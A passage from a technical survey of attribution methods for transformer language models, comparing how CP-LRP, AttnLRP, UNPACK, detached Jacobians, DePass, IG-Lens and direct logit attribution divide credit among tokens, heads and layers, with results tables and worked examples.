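On SST, CP-LRP agrees far better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP has a slightly better deletion score. In the deletion test, AttnLRP is better at finding the tokens that matter most, while CP-LRP is better at finding those that matter least. On IMDB, the two methods are practically tied on correlation, and CP-LRP has the better deletion score.

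Leave-one-out, the reference for the correlations, does no better than either method in the SST deletion test and much worse on IMDB. Redundancy is a likely reason. If a review calls a film both awful and terrible, masking either word alone may change the output little, so leave-one-out ranks both low, even though masking both may change it a lot. You et al. suggest that the longer IMDB texts contain more correlated features, which might also explain why freezing the weights helped less there.

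So, as with the product of three numbers, the better test depends on how many inputs someone wants to remove at once.

### Freezing one layer at a time

To find out where the two methods diverge, You and colleagues started from AttnLRP and froze the attention weights in some layers but not others. These are some of the combinations they tested:

| Layers with frozen weights | SST correlation | SST deletion | IMDB correlation | IMDB deletion |
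|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the correlation improves mostly when the middle and later layers are frozen, and the best combination keeps AttnLRP's rules in the first six layers. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less clearly. On IMDB, freezing the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 but raises the deletion score, so the same change is worse by one test and better by the other.

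The SST deletion scores also vary erratically with which layers are frozen. Freezing layers 2 to 12 gives 0.98, and freezing layer 1 as well lowers the score to 0.79, yet freezing only layer 1 raises it slightly. One layer can therefore change the score by almost five times the 0.04 gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. That gap looks too small to show that AttnLRP is better, whereas the difference in correlation is large and changes fairly smoothly from layer to layer.

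You et al. offer two explanations for the softmax error. The first is that a softmax with equal scores returns equal weights, so relevance propagation spreads credit over inputs that had no effect. This doesn't quite fit AttnLRP's rule, which multiplies by the score and so passes nothing back when every score is zero. The second is that the rule relies on the slope at the actual scores, which may poorly predict the effect of a change as large as removing a token. The decisive query above is an extreme case of this.

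### The case for crediting the weights

Achtibat and colleagues object that freezing attention weights makes it impossible to attribute the output to queries and keys, which rules out studying the parts of a head that determine where it attends. They also argue that freezing makes the explanation less faithful, with evidence from larger and newer models than BERT.

In deletion tests on LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on IMDB reviews and CP-LRP scored 1.72. When the model predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles, the scores were 10.93 and 7.85. Another test used questions about a passage and checked whether the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer. On Mixtral 8x7b, it did 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, the rates were 94% and 91%.

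The attention rule may account for only part of these gaps. Mixtral uses a softmax to route each token to a few of several feed-forward layers, and those layers are gated. Achtibat and colleagues attribute AttnLRP's larger advantage on Mixtral to these extra nonlinearities. In image models with standard attention and feed-forward layers, AttnLRP had a deletion score of 6.19 and CP-LRP 6.06 when both used the same noise-reduction rule. For such models, Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax, as CP-LRP does, if speed is a priority. BERT has the same standard components, so the results of You and colleagues conflict with this evidence less than they seem to from the headline numbers.

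The question-answering test also assumes that the model relies only on the answer's own words, which Achtibat and colleagues concede isn't entirely accurate. In LLaMA-style heatmaps for one question about a 1922 Everest expedition, AttnLRP highlights the right number most strongly, while CP-LRP puts much of its credit on the marker that opens the text. Attention heads often do attend to that marker, so the AttnLRP heatmap could misdescribe the computation even though readers will find it more plausible.

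Like the Shapley value, deletion tests depend on unrealistic inputs, here half-masked sentences, as both groups of researchers acknowledge. The choice of replacement also matters. For the two-token head, freezing is exactly right if the tester zeroes values but gets the order wrong if the tester masks tokens. You et al. masked tokens, and CP-LRP still came closer on SST, so one can't predict the result for twelve layers of heads from the small example.

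Another reason for caution is that most of CP-LRP's original advantage over plain gradient times input came from its treatment of normalization, which AttnLRP handles in essentially the same way. *XAI for Transformers* ran insertion tests on SST-2, a version of SST, in which it added tokens back and averaged the probability of the correct class. Plain gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised the score to 0.855, freezing only the normalization factors raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. On IMDB, freezing only the attention weights made the score slightly worse.

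Arras and colleagues describe three decomposition methods for transformers, CP-LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit, each of which performed best in earlier evaluations. ALTI-Logit also freezes the attention weights, but it stops at the feed-forward layers and lists their outputs as separate entries. The earlier evaluations used different models, competing methods and tests, so they give little guidance on which rule to trust.

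### A third each for keys, queries and values

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, divides a head's credit three ways. They argue that two assumptions about the architecture are enough to answer questions about components, routes and tokens together. The first is that attention and feed-forward layers share the form φ(S)·U, in which the weights φ(S) select among the values U. In a head, the values come from earlier positions. In a feed-forward layer, each neuron's activation is the weight and its fixed output vector is the value. The second assumption is that every component reads from the residual stream.

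Freezing the selections turns the model into a graph, and UNPACK traces credit backward through it:

1. It scores each component by how far its output points toward the target token's logit.
2. It divides a head's score among source positions, or a feed-forward layer's score among neurons, according to how much each one added in the direction of the output.
3. It divides each position's share equally among the key, query and value, and each of these among the earlier components that produced it. A neuron's share goes to the components that activated it.
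4. It repeats the last two steps until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

In the two-token head, step 2 assigns 2 to A and 3 to B, as CP-LRP does. A third of each amount then moves to the query's position, so A keeps 1.33, B keeps 2 and the query gets 1.67. A sentence that steers a head would therefore get substantial credit, even if the head's attention is decisive. But the one-third share is a convention. If both tokens had the same key, the query couldn't affect the weights, but this rule would apparently still give it a third of the credit, while AttnLRP would correctly give it zero.

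In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues compared variants that sent credit back through the key alone with variants that used all three routes. The task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary, the indirect object. Mary's name got more credit than the first mention of John on 55% to 78% of prompts when credit went through the key alone, and on 99% when it went through all three routes.

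The September 2026 version identifies one choice in the recursion that the structure doesn't determine, which is how to divide credit in step 2 after the first pass. Dividing it according to attention weight alone favours the opening marker, which receives much attention but adds little to the output. On the indirect-object prompts, the marker became the highest-scoring position 32% of the time under this rule and never under the rule Chen and colleagues chose.

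The equal thirds seem no more forced than that choice. UNPACK also has a setting that limits division by small numbers. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum inflates the credit. Without the limit, the method passed a deletion test on 53% of 15 short prompts, which is chance level. At every tested setting from 0.2 upward, it passed on all 15. The limit makes UNPACK somewhat less exact, because it then conserves credit only up to this adjustment. The two assumptions may determine which parts connect to which, but not how much credit each connection carries.

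### What the total should be

Chen and colleagues ran deletion tests on 300 ordinary sentences to compare UNPACK with AttnLRP, CP-LRP and Information Flow Routes, which ignores the target token. They report that UNPACK passes the same faithfulness test as methods designed specifically for tokens. They measured the target's probability instead of its logit because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

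The same constant can make an exact decomposition unreliable. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the target's raw logit is around −100. Relevance propagation has to distribute that total, so its scores summed to a negative number on 99.5% of examples, and AttnLRP passed the deletion test on only 6%. Conservation caused this problem by forcing the scores to account for an offset that has no effect on the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary and used every method to explain the remainder.

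### The repeated name

The indirect-object task is useful for comparing attention rules because researchers know a good deal about how GPT-2 small solves it. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that some heads detect the repeated name, here "John", and others pass this signal to the queries of *name mover* heads, which then attend to "Mary" and copy it. The second "John" therefore affects the output partly by changing where later heads attend, and a decomposition that holds attention weights fixed would miss this effect.

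Copying complicates the test because any mention of John may also make "John" more likely as the next word. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects with control prompts that contain three different names, so no name is repeated. They then measured the credit each position received for the repeated name's logit minus the indirect object's, as a percentage of all positive credit. The table shows the results for Pythia, a family of open language models.

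| Model size (parameters) | Third name in control, credit toward itself | Third name in control, credit toward another name | Repeated name, second mention | Repeated name, first mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 30.9 | 14.1 | 1.5 | 26.2 |
| 410 million | 19.9 | 1.9 | −18.1 | 48.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 15.5 | 4.4 | −39.6 | 41.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 32.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 35.1 |
| 6.9 billion | 14.7 | 4.1 | −29.3 | 33.9 |

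In the largest model, the second "John" counts strongly against predicting "John", while the first counts in favour. In the control prompts, a name in the same place counts in favour of predicting itself. UNPACK gives opposite credit to two copies of one word, which matches their roles in the known circuit. The exception is the model with 2.8 billion parameters, where the second mention gets about as much credit as an unrelated name. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model's circuit may be less structured, but UNPACK may also have missed part of it.

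Starting the trace from a head instead of the output makes it possible to check individual connections. In GPT-2 small, the heads that carry the repetition signal appeared among the sources of the name movers' queries in every trace, with a median rank of 1 among heads after the first layer. The other two connections checked had median ranks of 1 to 3 and appeared in at least 95% of traces.

They also tested interaction scores, which measure how strongly a component feeds later ones. They cut components' connections in the Pythia models and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlations between score and damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for connections into attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for connections into feed-forward layers. This is good evidence for the scores, but they are computed before the recursion, so the result doesn't test the division into thirds.

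### High credit with or without the task

First-layer heads dominate the rankings when they are included, and removing the task hardly changes this. The table shows the share of credit that some heads of GPT-2 small send to later heads in the circuit, on the indirect-object prompts and on the controls.

| Source head | Receiving heads | Share with the task (%) | Share without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
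| Layer 8, carries the repetition signal | Name movers | 1.46 | 0.60 |
| First layer, head 8 | Name movers | 13.26 | 13.61 |
| Layer 3, detects repeated names | Heads that carry the signal | 4.39 | 0.21 |
| First layer, head 11 | Heads that carry the signal | 13.86 | 14.40 |

(Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so layer 8 is the ninth.)

Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer heads to a bias term. These heads may be necessary for processing any sentence, but their large contributions are not evidence of how the network performs this particular task. The head that detects repeated names has a much smaller share, but that share falls by 95% when no name is repeated. Changes in contributions between matched prompts are therefore a better guide to the mechanism, though measuring them requires a second prompt and some idea of what the task is.

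A second task had a similar problem. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and Hanna and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in 2023. UNPACK gave the circuit's components a median rank of 10, against 22 for the rest. Most of the connections checked ranked only about tenth when first-layer components were included, but rose into the top four when they were excluded.

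## A language model rewritten as an exact linear map

Golden's linear map freezes attention weights, normalization factors and gates, and reproduces a language model's output almost perfectly for one prompt at a time. But other exact maps exist for the same prompt, and they divide the output differently among the tokens.

### One matrix for each token

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the work, Golden points out that every nonlinear step in these models has the form A(x)·x, where the multiplier A(x), such as a gate or a set of attention weights, depends on x. Holding A(x) at its value for the actual prompt turns each step into multiplication by a fixed matrix.

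Chaining the steps multiplies and adds these matrices until one remains for each token:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k.

Here x_i is the embedding of token i, the vector that enters the first layer, and y is the output vector that the model converts into logits. The vector J_i x_i is token i's share of the output. The sum has no constant term because the linear layers in these models have no biases.

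Golden calls the matrices the *detached Jacobian*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, one for each pairing of an input number with an output number. Software can compute it automatically, and "detaching" a quantity makes the software treat it as a constant. In Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Computing all the matrices for an eight-token prompt takes roughly ten seconds on one graphics processor.

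The tests covered Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, and the largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about one part in a thousand at 16-bit precision, one part in a million at 32-bit precision, and less than one part in ten trillion at 64-bit precision, which Golden used in the later version. Since the error shrinks as precision increases, it is probably all due to rounding.

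Golden calls the model "pointwise" linear because the match holds only at the original prompt, and expects the matrices to be extremely different even a short distance from it. Adding a token changes them. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote "The 201" one token at a time, the matrix for the start-of-text marker was different at every step.

Golden argues that this matters little for language models, because real inputs are always sequences of tokens and there is no obvious need to explore the space between them. This is a fair answer to worries about tiny changes to an embedding. But replacing one word in a prompt with another produces a second real input, and the matrices for the first prompt don't describe it.

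### Why the matrices aren't unique

Suppose we add a matrix M_i to each J_i and choose these additions so that Σ M_i x_i = 0. Then

Σ (J_i + M_i) x_i = Σ J_i x_i + Σ M_i x_i = y.

The output is the same, but the share of token i has changed from J_i x_i to J_i x_i + M_i x_i.

For example, two tokens might have one-dimensional embeddings of 1 and 2, with weights of 4 and 3. Their shares of the output are then 4 and 6, which add up to 10. Adding 6 to the first weight and subtracting 3 from the second gives weights of 10 and 0. The output is still 10, but the shares are now 10 and 0.

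The same trick works for long embeddings. For any vector v, let

M₁ = v x₁ᵀ / ‖x₁‖² and M₂ = −v x₂ᵀ / ‖x₂‖²,

and let the other additions be zero. Then M₁x₁ = v and M₂x₂ = −v, so v moves from the second token's share to the first's. Choosing v = J₂x₂ leaves the second token with nothing. By repeating such moves, we can give the tokens any shares that add up to y. For eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, the matrices have about 75 million entries in total, and exactness imposes only 3,072 equations on them.

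Even fixing every token's share wouldn't determine the matrices. Adding a nonzero matrix M_i to each token's matrix, with M_i x_i = 0 for each token separately, changes the matrices but leaves all the shares the same. This matters because many of the published findings concern the matrices, not the shares.

### Low rank and readable directions

To study a matrix, Golden uses the singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple steps. Each step detects one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output, with a strength called its singular value. The *stable rank* measures how many steps matter:

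R = Σ S_k² / S_max²,

where the S_k are the singular values and S_max is the largest. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02.

The first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B over 100 short phrases. The strongest directions often correspond to sensible words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Qwen 3 14B predicts "only", and its leading output directions in the later layers translate into words such as "bridge", "highway", "exit" and "only". Golden concludes that a few directions can approximate the whole computation.

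A low stable rank doesn't quite establish this, because it doesn't measure how large the embedding's component is along each input direction. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 100 and 1, and the embedding has a component of 0.001 along the first input direction and 1 along the second. The stable rank is 1.0001, but the second direction contributes ten times as much to the output as the first. A more direct test would be to rebuild the output from the top few directions and measure the error.

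The low-rank finding also depends on the matrices that this particular freezing produces, not on the prediction alone. Every prompt has an exact map made of rank-one matrices, whatever the model does. If s_i is token i's share, the matrix s_i x_iᵀ/‖x_i‖² has rank one and maps x_i exactly to s_i. Some of the low rank may come from depth, since long products of matrices tend to have one dominant singular value. Running the same analysis on an untrained model would show how much training contributes.

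Golden also used the matrices to steer models. The method multiplies the embeddings of a new prompt by matrices computed for "The Golden Gate" and mixes the result into a middle layer. Steered this way, Qwen 3 8B completed "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic representations. Steering is a better test than reconstruction in one respect, because two maps that are equally exact on the original prompt can have different effects on a new one. But Golden gives only three pilot examples and doesn't compare them with steering by other exact maps.

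### Which factor of a gate gets the credit

The architecture leaves some choices open even in a decomposition that adds no arbitrary matrices and comes from the model's own weights, as the detached Jacobian does. In SwiGLU, a common type of gated layer, each unit computes two numbers, a and b, and outputs Swish(a)·b, where Swish(a) = a·σ(a) and σ is the sigmoid function. If a = 2 and b = 3, then σ(a) is about 0.88, Swish(a) is about 1.76 and the output is about 5.28.

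| Treatment | Share of a | Share of b | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze Swish(a) | 0 | 5.28 | 0 | 5.28 |
| Freeze b and σ(a) | 5.28 | 0 | 0 | 5.28 |
| Average of these two | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0 | 5.28 |
| Tangent plane at (2, 3) | 6.54 | 5.28 | −6.54 | 5.28 |
| Freeze only σ(a) | 5.28 | 5.28 | 0 | 10.57 |

Golden freezes Swish(a), which gives b all the credit. Freezing b and the sigmoid instead is just as exact but gives a all the credit. Freezing only the sigmoid, as Golden does for layers that use Swish without a gate, fails here because it leaves the product a·b, which is not linear. The choice also determines what the map can represent. If a rose from 2 to 3, the unit's output would rise to 8.57, but a map with Swish(a) frozen would still give 5.28.

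Arras and colleagues' argument for crediting only the signal in an LSTM doesn't apply to SwiGLU, because it relied on a gate that never reaches zero. Swish(a) is zero when a is zero and has no upper limit, so a can make the output zero or very large, just as b can.

The reconstruction error is the same for every exact choice, but the token shares, stable ranks, readable words and steering results could depend on which factor someone freezes. A researcher could check this by recomputing the matrices with b and σ(a) frozen instead of Swish(a), which only requires detaching different quantities in the program. Words and ranks that appear under both choices would probably reflect the model. The researcher could then test which set of token shares better predicts the effect of replacing a token.

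### What changes when the gate gets more credit

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind for a different method, which they presented at ICML under its original name, *Dual Path Attribution*. The method starts with the output direction that raises the target token's logit and passes it backward through the model, keeping the normalization factors fixed. To score a token or component, it takes the dot product of that part's vector and the direction that arrives at its position. One backward pass is enough to score every part of the model.

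At each gated unit, the method gives a fraction p of the credit to b and the rest to a. It computes b's part by freezing Swish(a) and a's part by freezing b and σ(a), so the two parts add up to the unit's output for any p. In attention, it can likewise give a fraction p to the values and divide the rest equally between queries and keys. If p = 1 in both places, all the credit goes to b and the values, which appears to match Golden's freezing.

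The researchers tested different values of p on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by ranking the tokens of film reviews and the components that the model uses for the indirect-object task. They set the highest-ranked items to zero and measured the probability of the correct answer. Then they kept only those items, set the rest to zero, and measured it again. The score is the average probability in the second test minus the average in the first, as a percentage of the original probability. It can exceed 100% if the omitted items had been lowering the probability of the correct answer.

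| Fraction p | Tokens, p varied in gates only | Tokens, p varied in gates and attention | Components, p varied in gates only | Components, p varied in gates and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4 | 6.5 | 144.4 | 84.1 |
| 0.2 | 38.1 | 24.8 | 148.6 | 113.0 |
| 0.5 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 26.2 | 27.4 | 45.0 | 30.0 |

(When p varies in the gates only, the values keep half the credit in attention.)

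For ranking tokens, a roughly even split works best. For ranking components, giving most of the credit to a works better. The highest score in the gates-only test was 153.4, at p = 0.1. Giving everything to b and the values does worse than an even split on both tasks, and much worse on components. In the gates-only test, every row divides the units' output exactly, so exactness at the gate can't explain the differences in score.

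These results come from one model, and the scores measure only how well a ranking predicts the effects of setting things to zero. The balanced setting scored 38.3 on film reviews here but 30.2 in the paper's main comparison, so small differences between scores may not mean much, though the gap between 45 and 153 is large. Jantsch and colleagues use p = 0.5 as a default and suggest that adapting the fraction to the task is promising.

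Jantsch and colleagues' method isn't exact overall, because it passes credit through the softmax in attention with a rule like AttnLRP's, which loses some of the credit. They describe the loss as small, about 2.3% per layer. But by the time the credit reaches the tokens, they measure a normalized residual of 0.73, which apparently means that the sum of the shares differs from the logit by 73% of the logit's size. Gradient times input had a larger residual, 1.01.

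The rankings were still somewhat useful despite the loss of so much of the total. Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with *activation patching*, which overwrites a component's output and reruns the rest of the model to measure the effect. Across 1,024 attention heads on the indirect-object task, the correlation between the two was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39. They attribute this mostly to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order small errors can easily change.

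### Other sums over tokens, neurons and layers

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) divided a language model's logits among the tokens of its prompt two years before the detached Jacobian appeared. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to attention heads, neurons and chosen directions in the residual stream. *IG-Lens* instead divides a token's probability among layers.

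| Method | Holds constant | Passes credit through | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | Normalization, attention weights, gates | Values and gated content | Reconstruction error, a few steering examples |
| Oh and Schuler | Normalization, attention weights, slopes of neurons | Values and tangent lines, with a separate constant | Correlation with other importance measures, regressions on linguistic factors |
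| Hong and colleagues | Normalization, attention weights, neuron activations | Values and the outputs of neurons | Masking tokens, heads and neurons |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Normalization | Queries, keys, values, and both factors of each gate | Zeroing tokens and components, activation patching |
| *IG-Lens* | The hidden vector after each layer | The final normalization and softmax | Checks that the shares add up |

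Oh and Schuler replace each neuron's activation function with its tangent line at the actual input. They use the slope to assign shares of the output to the tokens, and they put the intercept in a separate entry with the model's biases. Using the tangent line can reverse the sign of an input's share. Swish multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input, and Swish(−2) is about −0.24. Holding the sigmoid fixed gives the input a share of −0.24, but the tangent line gives it +0.18 and puts −0.42 in the intercept. Both decompositions sum exactly to the output, but the first implies that the input lowered the output and the second that it raised it.

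To score a token, Oh and Schuler subtract its part from the logits, recompute the probabilities and measure the drop in the log probability of the next word. They don't rerun the model without the token. They tested a version of OPT, an open model, with about 125 million parameters. The scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms, so they contain information that those older measures lack, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate.

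Their main finding is that language models rely mostly on collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together, and less on syntax and on references to the same person or thing. This is another published result that may depend on freezing the attention weights, because a word then gets no credit for any effect its grammatical role has on where a head attends. Repeating the analysis with a method that credits queries and keys would test whether models still appear to rely less on syntax than on collocation.

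### A softmax over tokens inside each neuron

*DePass* carries a separate vector for each token forward through the layers, and these vectors always add up to the model's actual hidden state. At each neuron, Hong and colleagues keep the activation fixed and divide it among the tokens. They measure how strongly each token's vector matches the neuron's input weights, then use a softmax to turn these matches into shares.

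For example, suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron's input, and the activation is 2. A proportional rule assigns them 3 and −1, while the softmax rule assigns them about 1.96 and 0.04. Both pairs add up to 2, but the softmax rule gives a small positive share of the activation to a token that lowered the neuron's input.

The softmax also assigns some of the activation to tokens that contribute nothing to it, because a contribution of 0 still has a weight of e⁰ = 1. If one token contributes 3 and 99 others contribute 0, the first gets only about 17% of the activation and the other 99 share the rest.

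The rule also makes the shares depend on how the tokens are grouped. Hong and colleagues score the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" twice, once with word pieces kept separate and once with whole words. The three pieces of "Darrieux" score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, a total of 6.05. Treated as a single word from the start, "Darrieux" scores 4.12. The total for the whole prompt is the same both ways, up to rounding. In a decomposition that is linear once frozen, such as Golden's, the shares of the pieces would add up to the share of the word.

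Despite these oddities, the softmax rule did best in masking tests. Hong and colleagues compared it with the proportional rule and with a third rule that subtracts the smallest match from every match and then rescales. On a set of factual completions, masking the top 10% of tokens changed the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% under the softmax rule, 64.8% under the third rule and 59.4% under the proportional rule. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule is a heuristic, and they needed the masking test to choose among the three rules because all three add up exactly.

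*DePass* can also help find misleading text in prompts. A classifier checked the model's hidden states for signs of untruthfulness, and *DePass* traced the classifier's signal back to particular tokens. For Llama-2-7b-chat, adding a false statement to the prompt cut accuracy on one factual benchmark from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens where the classifier detected a problem raised accuracy to 25.7%, while masking the tokens that *DePass* identified raised it to 43.1%. *DePass* did better than the classifier alone in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and worse with two Qwen models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers.

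*DePass* did less well in other tests. When Jantsch and colleagues scored token rankings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it got 16.3 on factual completions, where a random ranking got 8.6. On film reviews it got −15.8, below the random ranking's 1.5. Their own method scored 28.1 and 30.2 on the same tasks. On Qwen3-4B, however, *DePass* scored higher than their method on factual completions, with 20.5 against 15.8. Which method scores higher seems to depend on the model and the task, as well as on the rules for dividing credit.

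### Dividing a probability among layers

*IG-Lens* computes a probability from the hidden vector after each chosen layer by applying the model's final normalization, output matrix and softmax. A layer's share is the change in this probability since the previous chosen layer or, for the first chosen layer, since a baseline, which is the average hidden vector over the sequence. If the probability is p₀ at the baseline and p₁, p₂ and p₃ after three chosen layers, the shares are p₁ − p₀, p₂ − p₁ and p₃ − p₂, which add up to p₃ − p₀.

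The paper derives these shares by integrating gradients along a path through the hidden vectors. Because the probability is a single number, the integral over each segment equals the difference in probability between the segment's two ends, whatever path connects them. Each share after the baseline is therefore the difference between two successive readings of the *logit lens*, an older tool that applies a model's final readout to its earlier layers. The softmax causes no problem because the method does not divide a probability among parts that act at the same time.

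The shares depend on which layers the user includes. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered a question about the capital of Vietnam, layer 12 got a share of 0.96 for the word "capital". Layer 12 was the first layer included, so its share covers everything from the baseline up to that layer. Including more layers would divide the 0.96 among them.

*IG-Lens* advises against using these scores to measure a layer's total causal effect. If a layer writes something that a later attention head depends on but the final readout can't use, the layer's share could be zero or negative, even if removing the layer would ruin the prediction. The paper argues that a method can't both include such indirect effects and make the layers' shares add up exactly to the change in probability, so it gives up the indirect effects to keep the exact sum.

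So far, the numerical checks confirm only that the shares add up. The paper also proposes a test that the method could fail. The paper defines a token's *onset* as the earliest layer by which most of the token's final probability has become readable. If the onset is meaningful, disabling that layer should lower the token's probability more than disabling a layer where little of the probability appears.

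## Direct contributions and the effects of removal

Every part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much each part adds to a logit without rerunning the model. This method, called *direct logit attribution*, gives an exact decomposition, but it can poorly predict the effect of removing a part, because the outputs of other parts may change as a result.

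At the position where the model predicts the next token, the final stream is r = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n, where c_i is what part i wrote there. A part can be an attention head, a feed-forward layer, a single neuron or the token's embedding. The final normalization divides r by a measure of its size, S, and the dot product of the result with a fixed vector w_t gives the logit of token t. Holding S at its value on this run gives

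logit_t = Σ_i (w_t · c_i) / S,

and part i's *direct contribution* is (w_t · c_i) / S. Any constants in the final step get an entry of their own. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a study of a model of the board game Othello, freezes S in this way to apply normalization to each part separately.

### A backup and a divisor

Suppose a main part adds 3 to the output, and a backup adds 3 only when the main part is absent. With both present, the main part directly contributes 3 and the backup contributes 0, for an output of 3. Removing the main part doesn't change the output, because the backup then adds 3. Removing only the backup doesn't change it either, but removing both lowers it by 3.

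The direct contributions would also be 3 and 0 in a model whose second part never does anything, but removing the main part of that model lowers the output by 3 instead of 0. Direct contributions alone therefore can't predict removal effects. The effects of single removals are also ambiguous, because they would still be 0 and 0 if both parts were useless.

The second example again normalizes the vector (3, 4), now written as the sum of two parts, (3, 0) and (0, 4). The output is the first coordinate of the normalized vector, 0.6. As before, freezing the length attributes all of the output to the first part, but removing the second part raises the output to 1.

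| Measure | Main part | Backup | Part (3, 0) | Part (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Effect of removing only this part | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

In both examples, the direct contributions add up to the effect of removing both parts, and so do the Shapley values. This effect is 3 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, assuming the output is zero when nothing is left. The effects of removing each part alone add up to 0 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second.

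### Layers that compensate and heads that erase

Wang and colleagues had already found that when they removed the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the indirect object's name, other heads began to copy it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about the sport a named person plays. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the effect of replacing that layer's output with its output on other prompts.

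They expected that replacing a layer's output would lower the top token's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, because it might also break later layers that relied on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, and late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which disables random units during training, can't be the cause, because the model was trained without it.

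The late feed-forward layers show a different kind of *self-repair* from a backup taking over. Suppose an early part adds 10 to a logit, and a later part reads that output and subtracts 7, for a net gain of 3. If someone removes the early part, the later part no longer subtracts 7, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. The direct contributions, 10 and −7, describe the sum correctly, but the 10 alone overstates the effect of removing the early part.

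Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of this erasure in a small four-layer transformer. They tracked how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream, using the projection ratio a·b/‖b‖², where a is the stream and b is the head's output. The ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together erased a median of 91% of the output. When they hid the first-layer head's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads, the ratio after that layer's attention was 0.91, compared with 0.12 normally. This shows that the later heads were responding to the early one, not writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

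Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts whose natural next word aligned with the first-layer head's output. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution credits the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the credit stayed the same when they fed the head unrelated text, so the head wasn't using anything in the prompt to choose the word. It acts almost as a constant, much like the first-layer heads to which UNPACK gives high scores with or without a task.

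Across ordinary text, the erasing heads' contributions offset about 61% of this head's contribution on average. Adding these contributions together is more informative than ranking the heads separately, but it requires knowing which heads belong together. The study shows that the problem can occur, but it covers only one head in one small model, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

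Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on general text, including a million tokens for one version of Pythia. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers had substantial self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the removal. In final feed-forward layers, individual neurons did much of the repair, often by erasing less than they had before the removal, though the neurons involved differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

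### Do backups switch on?

The backup in the first example supplies 0 when the main part is present and 3 when the main part is removed. Those two measurements fit both a backup that switches on abruptly and one whose output rises linearly as the main part weakens. At half the main part's normal strength, the first might still supply 0, while the second would supply 1.5. An experiment that only removes parts can't distinguish between them.

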